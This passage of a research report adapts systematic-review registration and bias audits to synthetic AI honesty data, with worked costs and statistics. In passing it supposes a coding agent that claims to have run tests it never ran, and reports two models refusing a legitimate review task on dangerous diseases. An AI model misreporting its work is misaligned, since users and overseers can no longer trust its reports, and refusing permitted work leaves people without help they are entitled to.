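Changing an outcome causes bias if reviewers choose the new one because of its result. Page and colleagues estimated that reviewers were 1.43 times as likely to add or promote an outcome when its result was statistically significant, but the confidence interval (0.71 to 2.85) included 1. They also estimated that reviewers were 1.26 times as likely to demote an outcome when its result was significant. If reviewers were hiding disappointing results, they should have demoted significant ones less often. Tricco and colleagues also found no clear link between changes and favourable results, although they had too few reviews to rule one out.

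In the TARG group's synthesis, between 49% and 66% of outcome discrepancies favoured significant results. Some authors probably chose outcomes that made their results look better, but carelessness may explain many of the changes. Tricco and colleagues suggest that some reviewers fill in the PROSPERO form without thinking much about which outcome is primary. A developer could be just as careless with quotas, entering 15 for every cell and then ignoring the number.

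The evidence of bias is clearer in abstracts. Page and colleagues describe a study of 182 reviews, about a third of them Cochrane reviews, in which authors were 2.66 times as likely to report a primary outcome completely in the abstract if it was significant. A protocol that specifies what a developer measures should therefore also specify which figures go in the summary.

Selective inclusion is the medical problem most similar to choosing among generated candidates. If a trial measured pain on three scales at four time points, a reviewer could pick whichever of the 12 results makes the treatment look best. Page and colleagues searched up to 2013 and found no study of how often reviewers do this. The discrepancy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well registration would control the choice of individual items.

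### Smaller effects in registered trials

The most favourable evidence for registration comes from clinical trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

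All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a measure related to heart disease other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Registration could plausibly prevent bias in this way, but it began exactly when the later period did, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. For example, drug companies may have had fewer effective new drugs to test. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the register opened in 2000, so many of them probably registered partway through.

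In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) compared trials within the same meta-analysis (a statistical combination of studies on one question) to avoid comparing different periods and treatments. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.81. For example, if trials registered in advance found that a drug cut the odds of a stroke by 20%, the others would find a cut of about 35%. The confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.02, so the difference could be due to chance.

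*Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (Grønfeldt, Husted and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement and found a much bigger gap. The effects below come from the 70 trials with usable data and are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| | Registered in advance | Registered late | Unregistered |
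|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 13 | 33 | 48 |
| Average effect | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Median number of participants | 105 | 60 | 49 |
| Median days to follow-up | 180 | 70 | 60 |
| Ran at more than one centre | 54% | 33% | 10% |
| High risk of bias | 38% | 67% | 81% |

Registration may not explain all of the large difference in the first two rows, because the other rows show that the teams that registered in advance also ran larger, longer and more careful trials. Any of these differences could shrink the measured effect. For example, a benefit from exercise might fade between two months and six. Only 4 of the 13 trials registered in advance reported a single primary outcome that matched the registration, so sticking to the plan is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

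This is self-selection, and it can produce a gap even if registration does nothing. Suppose careful teams find an average effect of 0.1 and careless teams find 0.6, whether or not they register. If careful teams make up 80% of those that register and 20% of those that don't, the averages are:

Registered: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20

Unregistered: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *The Effect of Mindfulness-based Programs on Cognitive Function in Adults* reports a significant effect in registered studies but not in unregistered ones.

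Self-selection would also affect early evidence about generated data. The first developers to register a coverage protocol will probably be those that already take coverage seriously. If their datasets have fewer gaps, registration may explain little of the difference.

### Better planning

Few researchers have measured the planning benefit. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* argues that writing a protocol helps reviewers anticipate problems and avoid overly ambitious projects. It cites a study in which reviews with published protocols met more of the standards in AMSTAR, a checklist for review quality. Part of this association may be automatic, because one of the checklist's 11 items is whether the reviewers designed the review in advance. Another study it cites found that reviews with protocols did not report their methods and results more completely than reviews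 without protocols.

Most of this benefit should come from writing the protocol, though registration adds a deadline. A developer who lists 800 cells and a limit on candidates for each will notice that some combinations make no sense or cost too much, even if the protocol stays private.

Registers can also help researchers avoid repeating each other's work, but only if researchers check them. Santos and colleagues found 20 reviews of light therapy in orthodontic treatment, many with similar aims and criteria.

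### Requirements, comparisons and penalties

Registration spread after the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made advance registration a condition for publishing a clinical trial in 2005. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials with a registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. But many authors registered late or not at all. Of 133 trials in Dechartres and colleagues' sample that started in July 2005 or later, 52% were registered in time and 17% were never registered.

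Santos and colleagues point out that the committee has no such rule for systematic reviews, although some journals, including the *BMJ*, require registration. Among reviews of light therapy, the share with a registered protocol rose from none before 2015 to more than 70% in 2024 and 2025. Registration may therefore become normal without a general requirement, but here it took more than a decade.

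A registration can reveal a change only if someone compares the plan with the result, and journals often don't. *Methodological Rigor and Integrity of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses From Nursing‐Affiliated Institutions* in North Africa found 19 reviews that reported a PROSPERO registration. Two gave incorrect registration numbers. In one case, the registration details belonged to a different review by researchers in another country. An editor or peer reviewer could have found these errors in minutes by looking up the record.

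Only one of the 89 articles in the TARG group's synthesis reports an attempt to correct the discrepancies it found. The researchers checked every trial published in five journals over six weeks and sent the editors 58 letters, one for each trial with a discrepant outcome. In a later experiment, giving peer reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. The information may not be enough if no one is responsible for checking it. Another team has tested, only in a feasibility study, whether journals could assign one reviewer specifically to compare each paper with its registration.

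Anyone checking a published study against its plan also needs to know which document to treat as the plan. Some researchers argue for using a trial's full protocol instead of its registration, because teams update protocols more often. The TARG group suggests naming one public document as the official version and having all others refer to it. That document has to be current and accessible. Santos and colleagues found that PROSPERO still listed 90 of 125 published reviews as "ongoing".

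Other registers may do better than PROSPERO. Ferreira, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *What evidence syntheses reveal about PROSPERO, INPLASY, OSF, the Research Registry, and protocols.io*, found that INPLASY's records were about four times as likely as PROSPERO's to have an updated status, though the study's corresponding author works for INPLASY. The study also found that readers needed the authors' permission to open several protocols on the Open Science Framework (OSF), even though the published reviews linked to them.

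Penalties are the weakest part of the system. The TARG group warns that a rule that people often ignore, rarely monitor and never enforce can do harm by giving readers a false impression of rigour. No study has tested requirements, comparisons and penalties separately, so their importance is inferred from how registration has failed without them.

### Which of these exist for AI data

No journal, conference or regulator appears to require developers to register a coverage protocol before they generate data. The nearest equivalents, such as Vaccaro's template, PREP-Eval and STREAM, are voluntary and cover experiments or evaluations.

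Nobody has the job of comparing plans with finished datasets either, although parts of the comparison would be easier than in medicine. Deciding whether two measures of eyesight count as the same outcome takes expertise, whereas a program can determine whether a cell has 15 accepted conversations or nine. A person would still need to check that they belong there. The greater difficulty is that AI companies rarely release their alignment data. The independent party that McCaslin and colleagues propose for dangerous details could also receive the protocol and the dataset, compare them and publish the result.

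Penalties exist only where researchers impose them on themselves, as Xu and Chen did when they downgraded their own results. Conferences could make such a downgrade compulsory for datasets registered late. A company that buys training data could go further and check a sample from every cell against the registered criteria, then withhold payment for quotas the supplier did not meet. A laboratory that generates its own data has no such customer, so it would need to let a team that doesn't depend on the dataset being finished on time enforce the criteria and quotas.

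## Auditing a finished dataset for selection bias

A team that enforces a protocol must check whether the finished dataset matches it. Counting the conversations in each cell is not enough, because a cell can reach its quota of 15 even if the critic has rejected every complicated case. A bias audit is a structured check of whether the developer's selection method distorted the dataset. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers still lack a unified framework for auditing generated data before training. Medicine has two well-developed tools for auditing systematic reviews.

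### How ROBIS and AMSTAR 2 work

Assessors use ROBIS (Risk Of Bias In Systematic reviews; Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) to judge whether a review's methods could have distorted its results or conclusions. They may first check whether the review's question matches the one they want answered. They then look for problems in four domains: the eligibility criteria, the search and selection of studies, the collection and appraisal of data, and the synthesis. Finally, they judge the risk of bias in the review as a whole.

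In each domain, assessors answer several "signalling questions", such as whether two people screened the studies. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no and no information. Assessors record their evidence, then rate their concern as low, high or unclear.

A review can be rated at low overall risk of bias even if all its studies are badly biased, provided its conclusions take this into account. The same principle works for evaluation data, because a developer whose test contains little Swahili can limit its claims to other languages. It works less well for training data, because a warning in the documentation doesn't change what a model learns from lopsided examples.

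*AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) has 16 questions about how well reviewers did their work. It treats seven as critical, including whether the reviewers registered a protocol beforehand, searched adequately and justified each exclusion. One critical flaw reduces confidence in the review to low, and two or more reduce it to critically low. Assessors may choose a different set of critical questions, but should do so before they start.

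ROBIS has a separate answer for missing information, whereas AMSTAR 2 assessors must answer no. The AMSTAR 2 rule seems better for generated data, because a pipeline can log every candidate automatically and a missing record is usually the developer's choice. The rule might also reduce disagreement between assessors. When two people tried ROBIS on eight reviews, they agreed on 18 of 20 ratings for Cochrane reviews, which usually describe their methods in detail, but on only 8 of 20 for the others. They disagreed partly because they handled missing information differently.

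Lunny, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, applied ROBIS and AMSTAR 2 to the same reviews. They rated 81% at high risk of bias with ROBIS and 73% as low or critically low quality with AMSTAR 2. The tools gave opposing ratings for 9% of the reviews. The median assessment took 64 minutes with ROBIS and 51 with AMSTAR 2. Even after extensive training, assessors agreed no more than 70% of the time on about a quarter of the questions in each tool. Because the high-risk rating applied to about four in five reviews, it does little to help readers choose between them, so they also need the reasons for each rating.

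### ROBIS questions for generated data

ROBIS is intended for health care, and its designers left open whether to extend it to other fields. The right-hand column below is a new, untested adaptation.

| ROBIS domain | Question about a review | Question about a generated dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | Did the reviewers set clear, suitable criteria in advance? | Did the developer fix the map, quotas and inclusion criteria before generation, and do they suit the dataset's purpose? |
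| Identification and selection | Did the search find the eligible studies, and did screening keep them? | Did the generator write candidates for the whole map, and did the critic keep sound ones at similar rates in every cell? |
| Data collection and appraisal | Did the reviewers record the data accurately and assess each study for bias? | Did the developer put items in the right cells and check them for errors and contradictions? |
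| Synthesis and findings | Did the reviewers combine the results properly and allow for missing ones? | Do the final proportions follow the plan, and do the coverage figures count unfilled cells? |

The optional first phase also applies to auditing a finished dataset. Before looking at the proportions, a hospital that wants an honest medical assistant should check that the dataset's definition of honesty includes admitting uncertainty.

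### Why an audit should not end in a score

The designers of both tools tell assessors not to add up the answers. Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005) show why in *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*. They scored 28 studies of ultrasound for a urinary condition in children on one 14-question checklist, weighting the questions in five different ways. The best and worst studies mostly kept their places, but the order of those in the middle depended on the weighting.

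The choice of weights also affected the conclusions. For standard ultrasound, three of the weightings suggested that better studies found the test less accurate, while the other two suggested no difference. For ultrasound with a contrast agent, four weightings suggested that better studies found the test more accurate, and one suggested the opposite. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but a reviewer who used a single weighting would not have known that others gave different results.

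Cut-offs cause similar trouble. According to *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*, 29% of the trials in one meta-analysis met that analysis's standard for high quality, but only 8% would have met a cut-off roughly equivalent to the one used in two later meta-analyses.

Suppose one dataset passes nine of ten audit questions but fails the tenth because the critic rejected nearly every Swahili conversation. Another fails three questions because the developer left out version numbers and dates. The first scores 90% and the second 70%, although the first is worse for Swahili speakers.

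A judgment with reasons is more useful. For the honesty dataset, one entry might read, "Selection bias is a high concern for conversations among several agents. Their share fell from 25% to 20%, and 30 of 100 rejected conversations were sound." This tells the developer which part of the pipeline to fix, and a user who needs only ordinary chats can see that the problem may not matter for them.

### Comparing planned and actual shares

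The simplest check is to compare the proportions in the plan with those in the finished dataset. Total variation distance summarises the difference:

TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the planned share of category i and qᵢ is its actual share. The result is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1, or 100 percentage points, if they have no category in common. In the honesty dataset, uneven screening changed the balance between the four settings:

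| Setting | Planned | Actual | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 25% | 30% | 5 |
| Coding agent | 25% | 26.7% | 1.7 |
| Computer-use agent | 25% | 23.3% | 1.7 |
| Several agents | 25% | 20% | 5 |

The differences add up to about 13.3 points, and half of that is 6.7. The formula halves the sum because every surplus conversation in one setting corresponds to a missing one in another. To restore the plan, the developer would have to replace 6.7% of the dataset, or 800 conversations.

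The distance between a dataset and its plan can be small even when the dataset has a serious gap. If the dataset matched the plan except that it had no Swahili conversations among several agents, 40 of the 800 cells would be empty, but the distance would be only 5 points. If only one cell were empty, the distance would be about 0.1 points. An auditor should therefore also list the cells that fell furthest below their quotas.

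An auditor who estimates the shares from a sample has to allow for chance. If people label 100 conversations from a dataset split evenly across the four settings, the sample's distance from an even split will average about 7 points, as large as the real shift above. With 1,000 conversations, the average falls to about 2 points.

### Looking for gaps the map cannot show

An auditor can find some of the gaps in the developer's map by using a second taxonomy, drawn from people or records that did not contribute to the map. For the honesty dataset, the auditor might sort conversations by the kind of dishonesty the situation invites: a false statement, an omission, an exaggeration, false certainty, or a claim to have done work the model never did.

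Suppose 8,400 of the 12,000 conversations invite a false statement and only 240 invite an omission. This could happen even if all 800 cells on the original map were full. The developer never promised a particular number of omissions, so the shortfall doesn't break the protocol. It is still a concern if the stated purpose was to teach honesty in general.

To help explain the gap, the auditor can run a random 400 of the original prompts through a model from a different family and apply the same critic and taxonomy to the results. Changing the model altered the political slant of Bloom's questions, so some difference is likely. The auditor should also rerun the original generator, because two runs of the same model will differ somewhat.

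If 8% of the second model's conversations invite omissions, compared with 2% in both runs of the first model, then the prompts allow such conversations but the first model rarely writes them. If the figure is 2% every time, the cause could be the prompts or a shared tendency of the models to leave such conversations out. An auditor can test this by explicitly asking both models for conversations that invite omissions.

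### Reading accepted and rejected items

People should then read a random sample of the accepted conversations without seeing the critic's verdicts or the cell labels. They check whether each conversation meets the inclusion criteria and assign it to a cell.

A sample of 300 conversations will usually reveal a widespread problem. If 2% of the dataset teaches the model to lie, the readers will see six such conversations on average and have about a 0.2% chance of seeing none. But if the fault affects only the 15 conversations in one cell, they have about a 68% chance of missing it. Reading one conversation from each of the 800 cells would find any cell that is entirely bad.

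Reviewing the rejected conversations shows how much of an imbalance came from the critic. The dataset contains 3,600 ordinary chats and 2,400 multi-agent conversations, a gap of 1,200. The critic wrongly rejected an estimated 20 ordinary chats and 480 multi-agent conversations. If everything it accepted was sound, the generator wrote 3,620 sound ordinary chats and 2,880 sound multi-agent conversations, a gap of 740. The critic's mistakes therefore account for 460 of the 1,200, or 38%, and weaker multi-agent candidates account for the other 740. A more accurate critic would help, but the developer also needs better prompts for multi-agent conversations.

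The auditor should also count refusals. A conversation that the generator refused to write never reaches the critic, so it won't appear among the rejected items.

### Testing behaviour in thin cells

A gap in a dataset may not affect the model trained on it. For example, training on health data alone improved behaviour in many other subjects. The auditor can check whether a gap matters by comparing the trained model's honesty in cells with few conversations and in cells with many. The test conversations should be new and preferably come from a different generator or from people.

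A thin cell may also be a hard one, so the auditor needs to run the same tests on a model that never trained on the dataset. Suppose training raises honest answers from 70% to 95% in full cells and from 60% to 85% in thin ones. The trained model is still less honest in the thin cells, but both groups improved by 25 points, which suggests that training helped both about equally. If honesty in the thin cells rose only to 65%, the developer should generate more conversations for them.

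The auditor will usually have to combine cells that contain few conversations for this test. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 85% requires about 140 conversations per group, and measuring a difference in improvement requires more. This test gives the most direct evidence of whether a gap matters, but it covers only behaviour the auditor thought to test.

### An audit of 445 benchmarks

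In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out a large audit of language model benchmarks. They examined published papers, without rerunning the pipelines, and asked whether each benchmark measures what its creators say it measures.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reduced those to 522, and human experts kept 445. No expert read the 1,667 papers that the model excluded. The researchers checked the model on a sample of 50, where its F1 score was 84%, and they acknowledge that it may have made systematic errors. Their focus on conferences also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

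They found four ways of choosing test items. Many benchmarks combine several, so the middle column adds up to more than 100%.

| How the creators chose items | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: picking items deliberately from a defined subject | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keeping items that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: taking whatever data were easily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
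| Random: drawing items by chance from a defined subject | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Convenience sampling can distort a benchmark in ways its creators may not notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The figures are somewhat rough because two reviewers independently coded only 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The overall pattern is probably reliable because the weaknesses were so widespread. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

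Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define what they are measuring, avoid measuring anything else, build a representative dataset, and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for test items leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. In an accompanying checklist, Bean and colleagues ask creators to list the aspects of the subject that they left out. They suggest publishing the checklist with an explanation for every skipped item.

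The review recommends random or stratified sampling to make a dataset representative. Stratified sampling, which draws items from each category separately, transfers well to generated data because it resembles setting a quota for each cell. Random sampling transfers less easily because a random draw from a generator's output reflects what the generator tends to produce rather than the subject. This affects many benchmarks, since 31.2% of those in the review included items from language models.

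### What published evaluations leave out

Anyone auditing an evaluation from public documents will often find that basic information is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a platform that gathers scattered reports into one record for each model and benchmark. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Each record shows four things:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the report gives the settings needed to run the test again.
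- **Completeness:** how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is available.
- **Provenance:** whether the model's developer or someone else reported the result.
- **Comparability:** whether scores differ between reports, and which settings might explain the difference.

Reuel and colleagues chose not to give grades or pass marks, but they calculate completeness as a fraction. The median benchmark's description was 10.7% complete. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of results, and every agent result lacked the evaluation plan and limits. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no second score to compare it with.

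Even a complete card would not show that a benchmark covers its subject. Its fields describe the benchmark's goals, scoring and known limitations, but the platform leaves pilot runs and commitments made before testing to other systems, such as registers. The field for a link to a registration was empty for every benchmark. Some benchmarks may still have been registered, because the platform may have no automatic way to find such links.

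For 180 pairings that both developers and outside evaluators had tested, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outside reports contained an average of 16.6%. Some developers may have published the settings in documents that the platform doesn't read, but a reader comparing scores would still have trouble finding them.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found similar omissions in academic work. Only 18.4% of the language-model papers they could read in full stated when the test took place. They also cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 over its last two editions. The index is a summed score, so the fall doesn't show whether companies disclosed less about their choice of tests or about something else.

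Nobody appears to have surveyed how well laboratories explain their choice of scenarios in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's account of how researchers drafted and discarded Petri's seed instructions gives part of that explanation. An auditor would also want the discarded drafts, the reason for dropping each one, and a list of situations the researchers considered but never wrote instructions for.

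### Auditing private data

Laboratories rarely release their alignment data, so someone with inside access has to do most of the audit. Each step requires different material:

| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Compare shares | The registered protocol, and counts of candidates, refusals, rejections and accepted items per cell |
| Apply a second taxonomy | The accepted items, or permission to run a classifier on the developer's computers |
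| Use another generator | The full prompts and settings |
| Read accepted items | The text of items that the auditor selects |
| Read rejected items | The text, the critic's verdicts and the reason codes |
| Test thin cells | A model trained on the dataset and a comparable one that was not |

A developer can publish the counts in the first row without revealing any conversations, so outsiders could calculate the total variation distance. But they would have to trust the developer's labels, and they couldn't tell from the counts alone whether the critic rejected sound items.

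An internal team has the easiest access to everything, but its members work for the company whose dataset they are judging. An outside evaluator is more independent if the contract lets it publish an unfavourable judgment. For dangerous subjects, the evaluator could be a government AI safety institute. Every audit should include people who speak the relevant languages or know the subject, because an auditor who can't read Swahili can't tell whether the Swahili conversations are sound.

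The auditor, not the developer, must choose which items to read, for example with a public random number. To prevent later substitutions, the developer can hash every candidate as the pipeline produces it and give the auditor the list of hashes. The developer could still leave candidates off the list, but comparing the list's length with the number of calls to the generator would expose large omissions, especially if another company runs the generator and can confirm the number.

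The published judgment should list what the auditor could not see. If a developer provides only the accepted conversations, the auditor can read them and apply a second taxonomy but can't see what the critic removed. Under the AMSTAR 2 rule, the auditor would then have to answer "no" when asked whether the critic kept sound items at similar rates in every cell.

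## What a protocol costs

People would need far longer to audit the honesty dataset than a model would need to write it. A coverage protocol requires computing and expert labour, delays the work and leaves less freedom to change course. Computing is the easiest of these burdens to measure and probably the least important. Nobody appears to have published figures for a complete protocol for generated data, so the best evidence comes from systematic reviews and from pipelines that already use parts of one.

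### How long systematic reviews take

*Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 completed reviews from PROSPERO. The average review had five authors and took 67 weeks from its registered start to publication, with a range of 6 to 186 weeks. *The significant cost of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Michelson and Reuter, 2019) estimated that one review costs about $141,000.

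Much of those 67 weeks probably went on academics' other duties and on waiting for journals. Borah and colleagues cite an older analysis of time logs from 37 reviews by specialists at a private company, in which the median review took 1,110 hours, or about 28 full-time weeks for one person. A developer with staff assigned to the job should therefore expect a much shorter delay.

Reviewers also underestimate how long a review will take. In *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, teams reviewing animal studies expected to need a median of 6.8 months and took 11.5. Registration took another 1.1 months after submission, while PROSPERO's staff checked the protocols and the teams revised them. PROSPERO now publishes submissions automatically, so most of that wait has probably gone.

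The form takes little time to complete once a protocol has been written. In an early survey of PROSPERO's users, *PROSPERO at one year*, 79% said they had completed it within an hour, but 81% had written a protocol beforehand, so most of them were copying an existing plan into the form.

### What AI assistance saves

In 2024, two junior researchers separately reviewed the evidence on how new technology affects British productivity. One worked without AI, while the other used ChatGPT, Claude and two AI search tools. Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, recorded their hours:

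| Phase | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| **Total** | **117.75** | **90.5** |

AI saved 23% of the time overall, but selection and revision took longer with it. The researcher without AI had already read the papers more closely while scanning, and the clients thought the AI-assisted first draft was weaker. The comparison involved only two researchers and models that are now old, so the exact saving means little. The researchers also used the same inclusion criteria but agreed on only 4 of the 38 studies that either of them chose, so the two times are for different reviews.

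Other tests measured data extraction, in which reviewers copy facts from each study into a form. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial, reports a time saving of about 23%, though the confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers took 83 seconds per item with AI and 114 without, and their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85 with AI.

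The saving was larger in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*. Extraction by hand took 36 minutes on average, whereas the model took 27 seconds and a person then spent 13 minutes checking its work. Checking took up about 97% of that combined time, so a faster model would have saved almost nothing more. The same is probably true of generated data, where a model can write another conversation in seconds but a person needs minutes to read it.

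Some estimates are much more optimistic. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?*, by staff of the drug company Roche and the consultancy Cytel, found savings of more than half in 17 of 25 studies. According to *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a system called otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which its makers equate to about 12 years of work. Justin Clark of Bond University, in an article excerpted by Price, objects that otto-SR does only two of a review's big tasks. It doesn't design the review, for example. The equivalent task in a coverage protocol is choosing the map, quotas and criteria, which needs the most expert judgement.

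### What the computing costs

*LUMEN* (Huang and Lin, 2026) logged every model call in five automated reviews. Each review cost between $19.51 and $29.04 at March 2026 prices, excluding the researchers' time. In the most expensive one, two models screened 4,839 records and a third settled their disagreements. This screening cost $25, or about half a cent per record. *ReviewPilot* (2026) reports similar costs for extraction with a single prompt, from a quarter of a cent to one cent per paper.

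The choice of model can affect cost more than the number of calls does. On one of Huang and Lin's screening benchmarks, Claude cost $34.71 and a GPT model $0.33, and each found 9 of the 10 relevant studies. On another, Claude found 36 of 38 and the GPT model only 32, so a developer can't assume the cheaper model will find as many. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) estimates that costs differed by up to 96 times between the models it tested. It could not test two Claude models because they refused the task, which concerned dangerous diseases. For sensitive cells, a developer may have to pay for whichever model will do the task.

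Planning for coverage also adds model calls. On the same generation budget, Simula's simplest version could produce up to five times as much data as the full system. Davidson and colleagues argue that the larger dataset is still likely to cost more overall, because training costs much more than generation and a model can learn as much from fewer, better items. Their comparison leaves out the one-off cost of building the taxonomies.

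This argument applies better to their own datasets, which had up to 512,000 items, than to a set of 12,000 conversations, which is fairly cheap to train on. It is more persuasive for evaluations, because the developer must rerun every item for each model tested. For Bloom's four published benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues tested each of 16 models on three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour, a total of 19,200 conversations. Sets five times as large would have required 96,000.

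Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to conceive, refine and generate those four benchmarks. The most hands-on part of the usual process is generating small samples and checking whether they capture the intended behaviour. A protocol that added two weeks to each benchmark would make the work several times slower. But the few days don't include building Bloom or calibrating its judge, and the researchers did not check the scenarios against an outside map.

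### The price of the honesty dataset

To keep 3,000 conversations in each of the four settings, the developer needs about 16,369 candidates. Each candidate takes one call to generate and two to screen, for a total of about 49,100 calls, compared with 12,000 if the developer accepted every candidate without screening. At a hypothetical price of five cents per call, screening raises the bill from $600 to about $2,455. The real cost could be higher for long agent conversations, which take several calls to write.

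Human checking costs more. Suppose two people each read the 400 rejected conversations that the developer committed to audit in the registration, plus 200 accepted ones. At five minutes per conversation, this takes 100 hours in total, or $5,000 at $50 an hour. The developer also has to find two readers for each of the five languages.

The rule for disputes can change this figure a lot. Huang and Lin's paired screeners flagged 24% of records for human review on one benchmark and 28% on the other. If a quarter of the honesty candidates needed human review, it would take one reader about 340 hours. Rejecting disputed conversations and generating replacements avoids most of this work. A replacement costs about 20 cents, including the cost of candidates that fail, while five minutes of a reader's time costs about $4.

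The table shows what makes each cost grow.

| Task | Grows with | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Generate and screen conversations | Candidates | 49,100 calls |
| Check that each combination makes sense | Cells | 13 hours, at a minute per cell |
| Read one accepted conversation per cell | Cells | 133 hours for two readers |
| Screen again after loosening a criterion | Revisions and candidates so far | Up to 32,700 calls per revision |
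| Repeat the human checks | Revisions and sample size | Up to 100 hours per revision |

Doubling the number of languages while keeping the total at 12,000 conversations would hardly change the number of calls, but both tasks that grow with the number of cells would take twice as long. Keeping only the dimensions that matter therefore saves time. Dropping subject area from the grid, for example, would leave 80 cells and cut the reading in the third row from 133 hours to 13.

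Late revisions are especially expensive. Loosening three criteria, one at a time, at the end of the run would take about 98,000 more screening calls, twice as many as the original run. By comparison, a pilot of 900 conversations takes 2,700 calls. Hard cells also add to the cost, because each accepted conversation takes 15 calls if the critics accept one candidate in five, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary chat. The registered limit of 100 candidates per cell caps the whole run at 240,000 calls, or $12,000, so the developer knows the maximum cost before starting.

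### Costs that are harder to price

Vaccaro concedes that registration requires more planning and may occasionally force researchers to report analyses they later recognise as poor. She argues that hidden flexibility harms the field more than these burdens do, but gives no figures for either. She also considers the objection that compulsory registration would discourage unplanned discoveries, and replies that researchers can still explore if they label the results as exploratory. This reply answers most of the objection for training data too, provided the protocol does not restrict the early stages.

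Delay matters most when a developer has just found a failure. Suppose users discover that a coding agent claims to have run tests that it never ran. The 100 hours of checking would take two people more than six working days, and the agent would keep misleading users in the meantime. The developer should probably train on a quick, unregistered dataset, label it exploratory, and apply the full protocol to the dataset that replaces it. Testing the agent on new conversations before release would still be worthwhile, because a rushed dataset is more likely to contain contradictory examples.

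Publishing a protocol can also reveal sensitive information. The list of unfilled cells is very useful to an auditor, but an attacker could use it to find where the model has had the least training. Competitors could copy a coverage map that took months to develop. Publishing a hash first keeps the protocol secret only until the developer releases it. Afterwards, the developer could publish the totals and show the figures for each cell only to an auditor.

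Some of the money may go on bad data. Combining every category with every other produces cells such as a computer-use agent that faces replacement over a history essay in Hindi. The generator will probably write contrived conversations for this cell. If 80 of the 800 cells are like this, filling them adds 1,200 weak conversations, a tenth of the dataset. Simula combines only compatible categories. A developer with a full grid can get the same effect by deleting implausible cells before the freeze and giving a one-line reason for each.

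All this is harder for small teams, because much of the work doesn't shrink with the dataset. A hundred hours of checking comes to 30 seconds per conversation for a dataset of 12,000 conversations, but five minutes per conversation for a dataset of 1,200. Funding pays for larger teams in medicine too, where Borah and colleagues found that reviews with reported funding involved 6.8 people on average, compared with 4.8 for the others.

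Exempting small teams would shift some of the burden to other people. Vaccaro points out that without registration, the search for hidden choices is left to reviewers with tight deadlines and researchers who pay for their own computing, and often nobody does it. Shared materials would help more than an exemption. If a large laboratory or a nonprofit published a map and tested criteria for honesty, a university group could reuse them and write only its own quotas and prompts.

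### Three levels of protocol

A developer can adopt only part of the procedure. The hours below are rough guesses for the honesty dataset, since nobody has timed such a protocol.

| | One-page internal record | Sealed registration | Full external audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Purpose, map, quotas, model versions, criteria and known gaps | The whole protocol, hashed and timestamped, with a log of amendments | A sealed registration, plus outsiders who choose and read their own samples and test thin cells |
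| Human time | 2 hours | 140 hours, including 100 of reading | 300 hours |
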